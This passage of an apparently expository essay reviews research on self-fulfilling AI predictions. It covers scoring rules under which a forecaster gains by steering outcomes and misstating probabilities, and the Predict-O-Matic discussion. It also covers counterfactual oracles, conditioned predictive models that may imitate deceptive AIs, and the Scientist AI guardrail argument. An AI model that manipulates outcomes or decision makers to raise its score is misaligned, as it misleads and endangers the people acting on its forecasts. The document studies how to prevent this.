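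A designer who wants the bank to survive could break the tie by using the quadratic score and subtracting one point whenever there is a run. The rule stays proper because the deduction doesn't depend on the forecast. Honest forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% now earn 0.81, 0.16 and 0.01 on average. But the designer has to decide how good each outcome is for every question the system might influence. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, prefers symmetric rules, which treat all outcomes alike, because they avoid this task.

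The forecast with the highest score in the table, 97%, overstates the chance of a run. Raising the forecast from 90% to 97% raises that chance to 94%, which makes the outcome easier to predict and improves the score by more than the error lowers it. The forecaster could also exaggerate the bank's safety, but it would gain less because readers respond less to changes in low forecasts. Each extra point in the forecast adds 0.64 points to the chance of a run near 90%, compared with 0.4 points near 10%. Under the quadratic score, the best forecast is 100%, which makes the actual chance 94.6%. A forecaster that maximizes either score will therefore make a run very likely and overstate its chance, even though an honest forecast of 10% would have been accurate.

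### How dishonest the best forecast is

To find the forecast with the highest score, set the slope of S(p, f(p)) to zero:

g′(p) · (f(p) − p) + f′(p) · g(p) = 0

The left-hand term is the incentive to be accurate, which vanishes when the forecast is right. The other term is the gain from changing the outcome, which is the forecast's effect on the event, f′(p), times the forecaster's stake in the event. An honest forecast between 0 and 1 can be best only if one of these two factors is zero. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the chance of this is zero if the relationship between forecasts and outcomes is drawn from any of a broad class of smooth random functions. For any strictly proper rule, they also construct cases with a single fixed point where the world dampens the effect of every forecast, yet a false forecast scores higher than the honest one.

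Rearranging the equation gives a limit on the error of the best forecast:

|p − f(p)| ≤ L · |g(p)| / g′(p)

L is the most that the event's probability can change for each unit of change in the forecast. The limit grows with the stake g(p) and shrinks with the curvature g′(p), which measures how heavily the rule penalizes a small misstatement. For the quadratic score the limit is never more than L/2, and for the logarithmic score it is about 0.22 · L. If each extra point in the forecast changes the event's probability by at most a quarter of a point, the best forecast can be wrong by up to 12.5 points under the quadratic score and 5.6 under the logarithmic.

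For yes-or-no questions, a designer can make the error as small as they like by choosing a rule whose curvature is large compared with the stake. With g(p) = e^(Kp), for example, the ratio of stake to curvature is 1/K everywhere. If L is 0.5, setting K to 50 keeps the error below 1 point.

With K at 50, the penalty for a small misstatement is about 4,000 times as large when the true probability is 67% as when it is 50%, so a model trained with this rule might learn to predict well only near the top of the scale. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a strong guarantee has this kind of imbalance. The rule also makes forecasts nearly honest by giving the forecaster a strong preference about the outcome. It always gives a higher score when the event happens, so in the bank example it would strongly favor a forecast of 90% over one of 10%. Its mirror image would favor 10%.

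With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. A yes-or-no forecast can only move up or down, so a rule can penalise movement along that one line. A forecast over three outcomes can also move sideways, from one honest forecast to another that would earn the same score. The proof constructs a case in which a sideways misstatement shifts the real probabilities towards higher-scoring outcomes, raising the forecaster's score by more than the misstatement lowers it. However, the minimum error it establishes is only about a tenth of a percentage point when L is 0.1, so a proper rule might still keep the error small enough to be useful.

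Simulations suggest that errors under an ordinary rule can be larger. Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random worlds with five outcomes and, within a time limit, found the forecast with the best quadratic score in 948 of them. The average distance between that forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10, equivalent to moving 7 percentage points from one outcome to another. In a quarter of the worlds, the distance was above 0.138, or about 10 points. The simulated worlds responded strongly to forecasts, with an average L of about 0.56. A single forecast rarely has that much influence, but a system that answers millions of questions might.

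### Maximizing a score or learning from errors

All these results concern a forecaster that picks whichever forecast has the highest expected score, counting its effects. Training on past errors need not produce one. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, consider a model that publishes a forecast, sees the outcome and adjusts its forecast to fit that outcome better. The adjustment treats the outcome as given, although the forecast helped to cause it. On average, it therefore follows only the pull towards accuracy:

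g′(p) · (f(p) − p)

This is zero at a fixed point, so if the forecasts converge, they converge to an honest one. In performative prediction terms, the model ends up stable rather than optimal.

In the bank example, a first forecast of 50% leads to a 47.6% chance of a run. The model lowers its forecast, the chance falls further, and the forecasts approach 10%. A first forecast of 70% leads to a 71.8% chance, and the forecasts then rise to 90%. The bank can still fail, but the risk now depends on the first forecast. The process does not search for the outcome that is easiest to predict. Treutlein and Hudson consider this safer, partly because honest forecasts are more useful and partly because people could restrict the system to questions with a single, safe fixed point.

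A small change in training can reintroduce the search. If a developer uses reinforcement learning with each forecast's score as the reward, the reward includes the forecast's effect on the outcome, so training favors 97%. The same happens if the developer estimates an average score for every possible forecast and uses the best, or selects training settings by total score in an outer loop. All these methods appear to train for accuracy if you look only at the scoring rule. Even if training only corrects errors, the model may have learned some other objective that gives the same answers in training but different ones afterwards.

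### Predict-O-Matic

Abram Demski's 2019 short story "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" is about a very powerful prediction machine and the worry that it will make self-fulfilling prophecies. John_Maxwell (2019) replied on the AI Alignment Forum, in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, that such a machine would not look for them by default. A well-known stock analyst who thinks that a share will still be overpriced in a month might realize that publishing this view would make investors sell, and so look for a column that will still be right after people have read it. That search is an extra step that a trained model doesn't take by default, because it just turns data into a prediction and treats any data about itself like any other data.

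Lukas Finnveden answered in the comments that this depends on the data. If developers train the model on old records and then freeze it, its predictions cannot affect its score, so training does not reward it for anticipating their effects. If they release its predictions and train it on what happens next, a model that finds fixed points will have lower errors. John_Maxwell objected that gradient descent does not take such effects into account. Finnveden agreed that it treats the data as constant, but expected a method that tries random changes until something works to end up looking for fixed points. The later analysis by Treutlein and Hudson supports both. Correcting a model's errors in the ordinary way can lead it to a fixed point without any search for one, while methods that reward whole forecasts for their scores do make it search.

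They also disagreed about whether a model would come to represent itself, and the exchange did not settle the question. Evan Hubinger, another commenter, argued that training favors simple models, and that a model could predict its own behavior more simply by reusing its existing prediction machinery than by storing a separate description. John_Maxwell replied that a model could easily predict its own outputs without recognizing them as its own.

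Preventing a model from representing itself would not be enough to prevent self-fulfilling predictions. Vanessa Kosoy gave an example in the same comments, with two possible outcomes, A and B. When the machine predicts A, A happens 99% of the time. When it predicts B, B always happens. The machine has no model of its own influence. It estimates how often each outcome occurs and draws its predictions at random in those proportions. If it predicts B half the time, B happens in 50.5% of cases, so it raises its estimate for B slightly and predicts B more often. This makes B more common, and the cycle repeats until the machine always predicts B and is always right, even if B is a harmful outcome such as a bank failure.

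John_Maxwell's follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, describes other routes to the same result. Operators who doubt an answer may ask the same question repeatedly. If each new answer takes into account the public's reaction to the last one, the answers can converge to a fixed point. Two machines that have no model of themselves can also reach a fixed point together if each has access to the other's predictions.

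A machine may also treat another system's forecasts as certain to come true. Suppose it predicts by drafting a story about the future and revising it until it seems plausible. If a minister in the story consults the other system and gets a wrong answer, the story seems implausible, so the machine changes the answer. The minister then acts differently, which changes the ending and may require another answer. The revisions stop when the answer and the ending agree. In the comments, the author concedes that they might not always reach agreement, but expects a good search for plausible stories to tend towards it.

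The follow-up suggests asking the counterfactual question of what would happen if everyone ignored the prediction, and then asking what would happen if people took a particular action.

### Forecasts for each possible decision

A forecaster can be asked what will happen given each possible decision. If the forecasts affect the world only by changing someone's decision, they don't change what would follow from each option, but they still influence which one the person chooses.

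Suppose a regulator can try to rescue a bank with a loan, which works 50% of the time, or a merger, which works 25% of the time. A forecaster gives the probability that each plan will work. The regulator chooses the plan with the higher probability and scores that plan's forecast with the logarithmic rule. If the forecaster is honest, the regulator chooses the loan, and the expected score is −0.69. If the forecaster gives the loan only a 20% chance but is honest about the merger, the regulator chooses the merger, and the expected score rises to −0.56. The score is higher because the merger's result is easier to predict, even though the merger is more likely to fail. Nobody will discover the lie, because the regulator never tries the loan. Hudson takes these probabilities from Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, who proved in 2010 that no symmetric scoring rule for a single forecaster solves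 this problem if the decision maker always takes the action that looks best.

One solution is for the regulator to choose at random, giving every action some chance. Lying about the loan then lowers the forecaster's expected score, because the regulator might choose the loan anyway. But the regulator must be willing to take terrible actions occasionally, and must know each action's exact probability. If some of these probabilities are tiny, training a model this way takes an enormous amount of data.

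Another solution is a decision scoring rule. *Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, studies an expert who recommends an action and forecasts its result. The decision maker follows the recommendation and pays the expert according to the forecast and the outcome. To get honest recommendations, the payment has to reflect how much the decision maker values each outcome. An expert who earns more when the bank survives will recommend the loan. This works well if survival is all that matters, but if the regulator also cares about the cost to taxpayers, the payment has to reflect that too. The payment also gives the expert an open stake in the result, which an oracle was supposed to avoid. Hudson adds that such a scheme can fail if the outcome changes what the decision maker values or reports.

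### Forecasters who compete

Hudson's own solution uses at least two forecasters and scores each one relative to the others:

score = own accuracy score − average accuracy score of the other forecasters

The scores add up to zero, so if the regulator chooses a plan that is easier to predict, all the forecasters become more accurate but none of them gains. For each plan, the regulator believes the more favorable forecast, and then chooses the plan that looks best.

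Suppose one forecaster gives the loan a 20% chance and the other gives the true figure of 50%. The regulator believes the higher figure and chooses the loan. The honest forecaster gains 0.22 on average, and the other loses the same amount. If both say 20%, the regulator chooses the merger and both earn zero, but either could gain 0.22 by telling the truth. Exaggerating the merger's chances would not help, because the regulator would choose the merger and the exaggerated forecast would lose to an honest one.

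Hudson proves that in every Nash equilibrium, where no forecaster can gain by changing only its own forecasts, the decision maker takes the best action and all the forecasts for that action are honest. Among symmetric rules, only zero-sum ones can achieve this, so developers are unlikely to create these incentives by accident. Forecasts for the rejected actions can still be wrong, because nobody scores them. To get honest forecasts for those too, the decision maker can choose at random, but only among actions that would be acceptable anyway.

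A decision maker can choose among many possible actions by asking the forecaster to compare one half of the options with the other and repeatedly narrowing them down, so 1,000 options take about 10 comparisons. But the descriptions of the options have to be detailed. If someone asks only which restaurant to visit, the forecaster can still influence the choice of dish, for example by predicting a disappointing meal so that the person orders something cheap.

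Hudson tested the idea in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, in which training deliberately rewarded models for influencing the decision. Models trained with the ordinary score became more accurate about the chosen action but less accurate about the actions overall, and the decision maker's results stopped improving early. With zero-sum scores, accuracy and results both kept improving. Zero-sum training also reduced manipulation in models that had already learned it. It worked best when the competitors were two slightly different versions of the same model, and in that case it did better than removing the reward for influence. These results are encouraging, but the environment was artificial and very small.

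The proofs assume that all the forecasters know the same true probabilities. If they don't, the incentive to manipulate can return. Suppose both forecasters know the loan has a 50% chance, but only one knows the merger has a 25% chance, while the other puts it at 5%. If the better-informed forecaster is honest, the regulator chooses the loan and both earn zero. If that forecaster instead gives the merger a 51% chance, the regulator chooses the merger. This forecast is badly wrong, but the rival's scores worse, so the liar gains 0.08 on average. Using two copies of one model reduces such differences, and Hudson found no resulting dishonesty in the simulation, but leaves the theory of unequal information to future work.

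Using outside information in the scoring can also cause problems. A comment on *Conditional Prediction with Zero-Sum Training Solves Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* compares the scheme to a prediction market in which people bet on what would follow from each decision. If the organizer rewarded traders for improving on an initial estimate, they would prefer the decision with the worst initial estimate because it would have the most room for improvement. Hudson's scheme avoids this because the forecasters compete only with each other.

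It is also unclear how to train a large model this way from the beginning. In the discussion of *Safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules*, Hudson agrees that initial training on existing text is hard to include in this method. Hudson also doubts that training only on data that predictions cannot affect can produce incentives that carry over to situations where predictions have effects.

Finally, forecasting the outcome of each possible decision removes only the effects a forecast has by changing the decision. Even if the regulator's forecasters are honest about the loan and the merger, depositors who read that the better plan has a 50% chance of failing may withdraw their money before the regulator can carry it out.

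## Designs for AI that predicts without steering

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only if the forecast cannot affect the outcome. A developer can meet that condition by scoring an oracle only on forecasts that nobody reads.

### Counterfactual oracles

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, worked out such a scheme. They assume the worst about the oracle: it seeks reward, it is very good at manipulation, and at least one of its possible answers would get its operators to release it. If the operators always switched it off before reading its answer, it would have no reason to manipulate them, but no reason to be right either. Their counterfactual oracle therefore depends on a rare random event E, called an erasure:

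1. The oracle gives an answer o to a question about some quantity F, such as a share price in three months.
2. Usually there is no erasure. The operators end the oracle's run with a reward of zero, and only then read the answer.
3. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits for the true value of F and rewards the oracle by a proper scoring rule.

The oracle maximizes its reward by answering E[F | E], the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. A manipulative answer could work only if someone read it, and in that case the reward is zero.

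This design predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer, so the prediction can be wrong once someone does. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. Without a published forecast, profits ranged from 0 to 25. With a published forecast, a company earned 70% of what it would have earned otherwise, plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would otherwise earn 6, the network learned to forecast 6, and publishing this raised the profit to 7.8. A forecast of 10.5 would have come true. The network's error fell to zero on erased forecasts but not on published ones. More training could not fix this, because the network learned only from erased forecasts.

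Users sometimes want to know what would happen if no one read the prediction. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that will turn out false because someone acted on them. It also proposes a version in which predictions are erased only in the model the system uses for planning.

In the original design, if 1 answer in 100 is erased, the operators must ask about 100 questions to get one training example. Someone must also be able to check the erased answer without having read it. If the question is whether a medical treatment will work, a hospital must actually give the treatment when an erasure happens. After an erasure, the operators must not put the same question to a second oracle, because the first oracle could anticipate this and would then forecast a world in which people read the second oracle's answer.

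Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe a low-bandwidth oracle, which can choose only from a short list of answers that the operators consider safe, such as yes and no. This restriction limits manipulation but not self-fulfilling prophecies, because people always read the answer. The design suits questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not anyone hears it. Using several of these oracles at once is risky because two that can each send 5 bits can together send a 10-bit message that nobody has judged safe.

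### Asking a predictor about other worlds

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) starts from existing language models. It treats a model as a predictor of the world as observed through "cameras", meaning whatever process collected its training text. A prompt is an observation, and the model predicts what else the cameras would show if that observation were real. A user who wants good research can describe a situation in which capable people would have written some, and have the model predict the text.

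Conditioning a predictive model requires no new training method, and nobody has to give the model a goal. But a user can condition only on what the cameras would show, not on the facts behind it. When Hubinger and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 with the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it generated text saying that no single solution exists. When they added that the text was a technical report from ARC, a research group, the output said that the report "presents a full solution". The added description led to a stronger claim, but not necessarily a true one.

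They list five problems that they expect to be manageable:

- The model may predict fiction or a joke instead of real research.
- It may treat the observation as a prompt that someone wrote, and predict a longer prompt.
- It may predict its own output, in which case anything it writes counts as correct.
- If the observations clash with reality, it may predict a film or a simulation.
- The people it simulates may notice that they are in a simulation and change their behavior.

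They consider three other problems major. The model may predict the output of another AI, including output meant to deceive the reader. It may make self-fulfilling prophecies. It may also infer that its training data came from a simulation, and so predict whatever the people or machines running the simulation would do next. They call this last problem anthropic capture, and doubt that any choice of prompt can fix it.

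The danger of predicting another AI grows with the quality of the work a user asks for. In 1990 an exceptionally strong game of chess was probably the work of human champions, but by 2022 it was almost certainly the work of a computer. Suppose a model gives a 1 in 1,000 chance that a deceptive AI already exists and would fake the requested observation, and a 1 in 100,000 chance that people would produce it. Then

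P(deceptive AI | observation) ≈ 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.00001) ≈ 99%

If people had a 1 in 10 chance of producing the observation, the figure would be 1%. The first result assumes that a deceptive AI would be certain to fake it. If only 1 in 1,000 such AIs would do so, that result falls to 9%. Hubinger and colleagues accept that many deceptive AIs would not care about fooling the user, but they mostly assume that reading a single output of this kind is fatal.

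A user can lower the risk by conditioning on events that would slow AI down, such as a disaster that destroys chip factories. But no condition on the future can rule out a deceptive AI that already exists and can fake the evidence. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the method can safely achieve at most what a group of very capable people could do in perhaps five years in perfect circumstances. They hope this would be enough to help align stronger models.

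A user could try to avoid self-fulfilling prophecies by conditioning the model on everyone ignoring its forecast. But people rarely ignore a powerful forecaster, so the model might infer that something strange has happened, such as an AI takeover. A better option is for people to commit to ignoring the forecast whenever a random number generator gives a certain result, and for the user to condition on that result. This is close to a counterfactual oracle, and either design would do little to prevent self-fulfilling prophecies if another AI worked out what the forecast would have been and people acted on that. Hubinger and colleagues therefore prefer to condition on a world with no powerful AI.

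The plan also depends on the model still being a predictor. Hubinger and colleagues did not know when a model trained on human feedback would still count as one, and their precautions don't apply if it does not.

### The argument for Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues would train a predictor from the beginning so that it never acquires goals. Their design, Scientist AI, which Bengio and others proposed in 2025, has two parts. A Predictor estimates the probability that a statement is true, and ordinary software around it, the scaffold, decides what to ask and what to release. Their 2026 argument that the Predictor would be safe has four premises:

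1. The training data record text as claims that people made.
2. Training never uses the consequences of the Predictor's outputs.
3. Dangerous Predictors are rare, and training does not favor them.
4. A guardrail checks each answer before the scaffold releases it.

#### Text as claims

A language model trained on ordinary text learns to write what people write, including their lies and their ambitions. A typical entry in Scientist AI's data would be that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. It is true that the FAQ stated this, but whether the Earth is accelerating upwards is a separate variable, and the Predictor has to give it a probability. Only direct measurements, proofs and program outputs enter the data as facts. The Predictor's target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability of a statement given all the data, starting from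 a broad prior that favors simple explanations.

No finished method for this labeling exists, and the paper only sets out what one must achieve. Outside science and mathematics, most text consists of claims, so the Predictor would seldom see a confirmed fact about, say, politics. It might then learn to treat "X is true" as "well-informed people say X". Bengio and colleagues reply that a single fact can explain many claims by different people in different languages, which is simpler than explaining each claim separately. That is plausible when the sources checked the fact independently, but less so when they copied one another, because a shared mistake would explain their agreement equally well. The paper treats this premise as an assumption that developers should test.

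Correct labels do not remove decision dependency either, so an honest Predictor should be unsure wherever past decisions hide the effect of an action. Another drawback of the labeling is that a developer would have to train the Predictor from scratch instead of starting from an existing language model.

#### Training that ignores consequences

The paper defines consequence-invariant training by a symmetry condition. If two futures that are equally likely under the prior are swapped everywhere, both in the world and in the Predictor's answers, training must treat the swapped Predictor exactly as it treats the original. A training process that favored one of the futures would violate this condition.

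The paper illustrates the symmetry with a counter that moves left or right along a number line, where the Predictor's forecast partly influences each step. A Predictor that respects the symmetry cannot push the counter towards 5 from both sides, because it would have to push equally hard towards −5. It could still push the counter towards 0, which is its own mirror image, so the symmetry rules out only some kinds of steering. A half-trained Predictor will make asymmetric errors, so Bengio and colleagues require the symmetry of the training process and not of every Predictor it produces. They admit that this is hard to verify from outside.

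If developers chose between versions after deployment, they would create a selection loop and break the premise, because the version with the fewest errors may have made its own forecasts come true. Bengio and colleagues therefore allow developers to compare versions only on fixed data. Events after a release can enter the data for a later Predictor as ordinary records.

This rule is hard to follow in practice. A company that is losing customers will change something, and its engineers can favor what customers liked without writing that preference into any program. Even if every company followed the rule, customers could still choose between companies, and the products whose effects people preferred would survive. The paper's condition covers only signals inside the training process, so it doesn't address this selection by the market.

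#### Rare and not selected

The paper calls a Predictor dangerous if releasing its answers, even through the guardrail, would raise the log-odds of some chosen harm by more than a set limit, compared with releasing nothing. (The log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)).) It then groups Predictors into bands with similar training loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when their parameters are random. Let C be a limit on how many times larger training can make that share within a band. The theorem states that, at every step of training,

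P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C · R

If R is one in a million and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in 1,000. The bound holds because, after training, the dangerous share of each band is at most C · R, so the share across all bands cannot be larger. The hard part is showing that C and R are small.

Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, a Predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies, and it might have to approve 100 bad replies to each of 100 users for the chatbot to harm them all. If each error independently had a 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. They call this number illustrative and say that the theorem does not assume independence, but the number is so small only because the errors are treated as independent. A neural network uses the same internal features for many questions,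 so a single fault, such as treating a calm tone as a sign of safety, could cause all 10,000 errors. If 1 Predictor in 100 in some band had that fault, R would be at least 1%. The researchers concede in an appendix that coordinated errors can be much less rare if harmful errors barely affect the training loss.

They expect C to be small because nothing in training rewards the harm, so training could favor dangerous Predictors only by accident. But nobody can measure C or R directly. Finding many dangerous Predictors in a band would refute the claim that R is small, but failing to find any would not prove it. The paper also offers a weaker result that does not depend on C. As training brings the Predictor closer to the true posterior, the system becomes as safe as an honest Predictor behind the same guardrail. However, all real training stops early, and this result gives no assurance about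 a Predictor trained that way.

#### The guardrail

Before releasing an answer, the scaffold uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of the harm if the answer is released and if it is withheld. If releasing it would raise the log-odds of the harm by at least a set threshold, the scaffold withholds it. A rise in risk from 1% to 2% adds 0.70 to the log-odds, while a rise from 50% to 51% adds only 0.04, so the guardrail allows a smaller increase in probability when the harm is rare.

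Small increases can accumulate. With a threshold of 0.1, the guardrail would pass 100 answers that each add 0.05. If their effects added up, they would raise a risk of 0.1% to 13%. The paper therefore has to assume that an honest Predictor's answers would stay within the overall limit. The guardrail also relies on the same Predictor that produced the answer, so one blind spot can affect both the answer and the check. Finally, somebody has to define the harm. Bengio and colleagues say that a definition able to withstand heavy optimization would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They say theirs can be imperfect because they use it only in the guardrail and the analysis.

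#### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem covers only harm from misalignment in the Predictor itself. It does not cover misuse, mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, prompts designed to trick the system, interactions between several Predictors, or agents that people build on top of a Predictor.

That last exclusion matters because people want AI systems that act. A short program could query the Predictor for the results of each of 100 actions and carry out the one with the highest expected profit. That program is an agent, even if the Predictor inside it has no goals. Bengio and colleagues reply that the goal would at least be in code that people can inspect, with a guardrail to block dangerous actions. This improves on a goal hidden in a network's parameters. But profit may still be the wrong goal, and the program would tend to pick actions whose profit or safety the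 Predictor overrates, just as a language model tends to pick answers that its reward model overrates. Retraining a model on its own actions helped with other faults of predictors used as agents, but selecting the Predictor for how well its actions turned out would break the second premise.

### Answering with a set

Scientist AI's Predictor can estimate what would happen if any given forecast were published. The scaffold can therefore look for a fixed point, a forecast that is still correct after publication. If there are several, Bengio and colleagues let the scaffold choose among them by explicit, audited criteria, such as the lowest predicted harm. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) proposes a rule that leaves the system no choice to make, because a capable system might learn to use any choice to steer towards outcomes it favors.

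Heitzig also rejects counterfactual questions. If someone asks how likely an event is "if I never learn this answer", reading the answer makes the premise false. People consult an oracle because they want its answer to influence them, so Heitzig allows that influence and removes only the oracle's choice of answer.

In Heitzig's example, a founder asks an oracle how likely her start-up is to succeed, and her investors will read the answer too. A forecast of 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would be accurate once the investors had read it, though 0.8 is unstable because a slightly different forecast would push the actual probability further from 0.8. If the oracle picks one of the three, it decides the company's future, and the question gives it no basis for that choice. Heitzig proposes that it report a set of probabilities instead.

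Let f(C) be the chance of success after the oracle announces the set C, and f(∅) the chance if it gives no answer. An obvious requirement is that f(C) should lie in C. But the sets {0.1} and {0.9} both pass, which leaves the oracle with the same choice, and the useless answer "between 0 and 1" always passes. Heitzig asks for more:

C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}

A reader who hears the oracle's answer, a set of outcomes C, may narrow it to a smaller set C′ and act on that. C must contain exactly the outcomes that could result. Enlarging C can only add to the outcomes that could result, so the Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that at least one set meets this requirement and that one such set lies inside all the others. The oracle reports that smallest set, called the least fixed point.

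The oracle can find this set by starting with an empty set and adding outcomes. Without an answer, the start-up has a 0.40 chance, so the oracle adds 0.40. Announcing 0.40 would lower the chance to 0.31, so it adds 0.31 too. Announcing 0.31 alone leads to 0.23, and announcing both 0.40 and 0.31 leads to 0.27. The process continues down towards 0.10. The final set contains everything from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus scattered points up to 0.40. It leaves out 0.8 and 0.9 because the process starts below 0.8, the tipping point between the pessimistic and optimistic outcomes.

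A set with gaps is awkward to report, so Heitzig also considers answers that must be a single interval. This interval runs from the outcome without an answer to the fixed point that someone would reach by asking repeatedly. Heitzig proves this for cases where a higher forecast never lowers the outcome, and a range never leads to an outcome outside those its individual numbers would lead to. The founder breaks the second condition because ambiguity unsettles her and pulls the outcome towards 0.40, which for some narrow ranges is beyond what any number in the range would lead to. Her interval is still 0.10 to 0.40, since every range inside it leads to an outcome inside it. If the interval must include every self-consistent forecast, it becomes 0.10 to 0.90.

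An interval is too wide to use when it contains the probability at which the reader's decision would change. An investor who needs a 50% chance of success can turn the founder down after reading "10% to 40%", but one who needs 25% still can't decide. "10% to 90%" helps neither. Heitzig proves that the least fixed point covers everything from 0 to 1 only if no narrower set is self-consistent, but a narrower interval can still be too wide to use.

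An oracle's answer can still do harm even when the oracle has no choice over it. By the formula in Heitzig's example, announcing a probability of 0.10 to 0.40 leaves the start-up with a 22% chance of success, compared with 40% if the oracle gives no answer. Announcing the vaguer 0.10 to 0.90 leaves it with 41%. Designers still have to choose between the two rules, and the oracle must know how people would react to sets that nobody has ever announced. It can observe only what happens after the set it does announce, and Heitzig leaves open how to estimate reactions to the others.

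### One question for all four

Suppose a minister asks how likely a bank is to fail, and will publish the answer. Let the public react as in the earlier example of a bank run, where forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% come true. Suppose also that each system knows all this, and that people react to a range as they would to its midpoint. The table covers a bank with a 30% chance of failing if the minister publishes nothing, and a weaker one with a 70% chance:

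| Design | Answer for the 30% bank | Risk once published | Answer for the 70% bank | Risk once published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual oracle | 30% | 25% | 70% | 72% |
| Predictor conditioned on no announcement | 30% | 25% | 70% | 72% |
| Scientist AI, choosing the least harmful fixed point | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Set-valued oracle, single interval | 10–30% | 16% | 70–90% | 82% |

The counterfactual oracle estimates how weak the bank is before anyone says anything about it, which helps the minister decide whether to support it. If the estimate is published as a forecast, it immediately becomes slightly wrong because publication itself affects the bank.

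The conditioned predictor gives the same answer if it avoids all the failures that Hubinger and colleagues list. The minister might also ask it about a world in which the government has published a forecast of 90%. But a government that publishes such a forecast probably knows of serious trouble, so the predictor's answer would mix this evidence with the effect of the announcement. Scientist AI's Predictor has to learn to separate the evidence from the effect, because its training includes questions about what would happen if its own output were set from outside.

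Scientist AI gives a correct forecast and probably saves both banks. It also steers openly, by a rule that someone wrote. If the weaker bank is insolvent, a forecast that keeps depositors calm may only increase its eventual losses, and a rule that counts only this year's failure as harm would leave those losses out.

The set-valued oracle favors neither outcome, but it makes the weaker bank more likely to fail. Its answer also changes sharply near the tipping point, even between two banks that no forecaster could reliably tell apart. If the chance without an announcement is 59%, it reports 10% to 59%, and if the chance is 61%, it reports 61% to 90%.

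The minister could combine the designs by putting a guardrail on the set-valued oracle. Publishing "70% to 90%" would raise the log-odds of failure by about 0.68, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 would block it. Silence would keep the risk at 70% only if the public does not know that the minister asked for a forecast, because depositors who are waiting for one may take silence as bad news.
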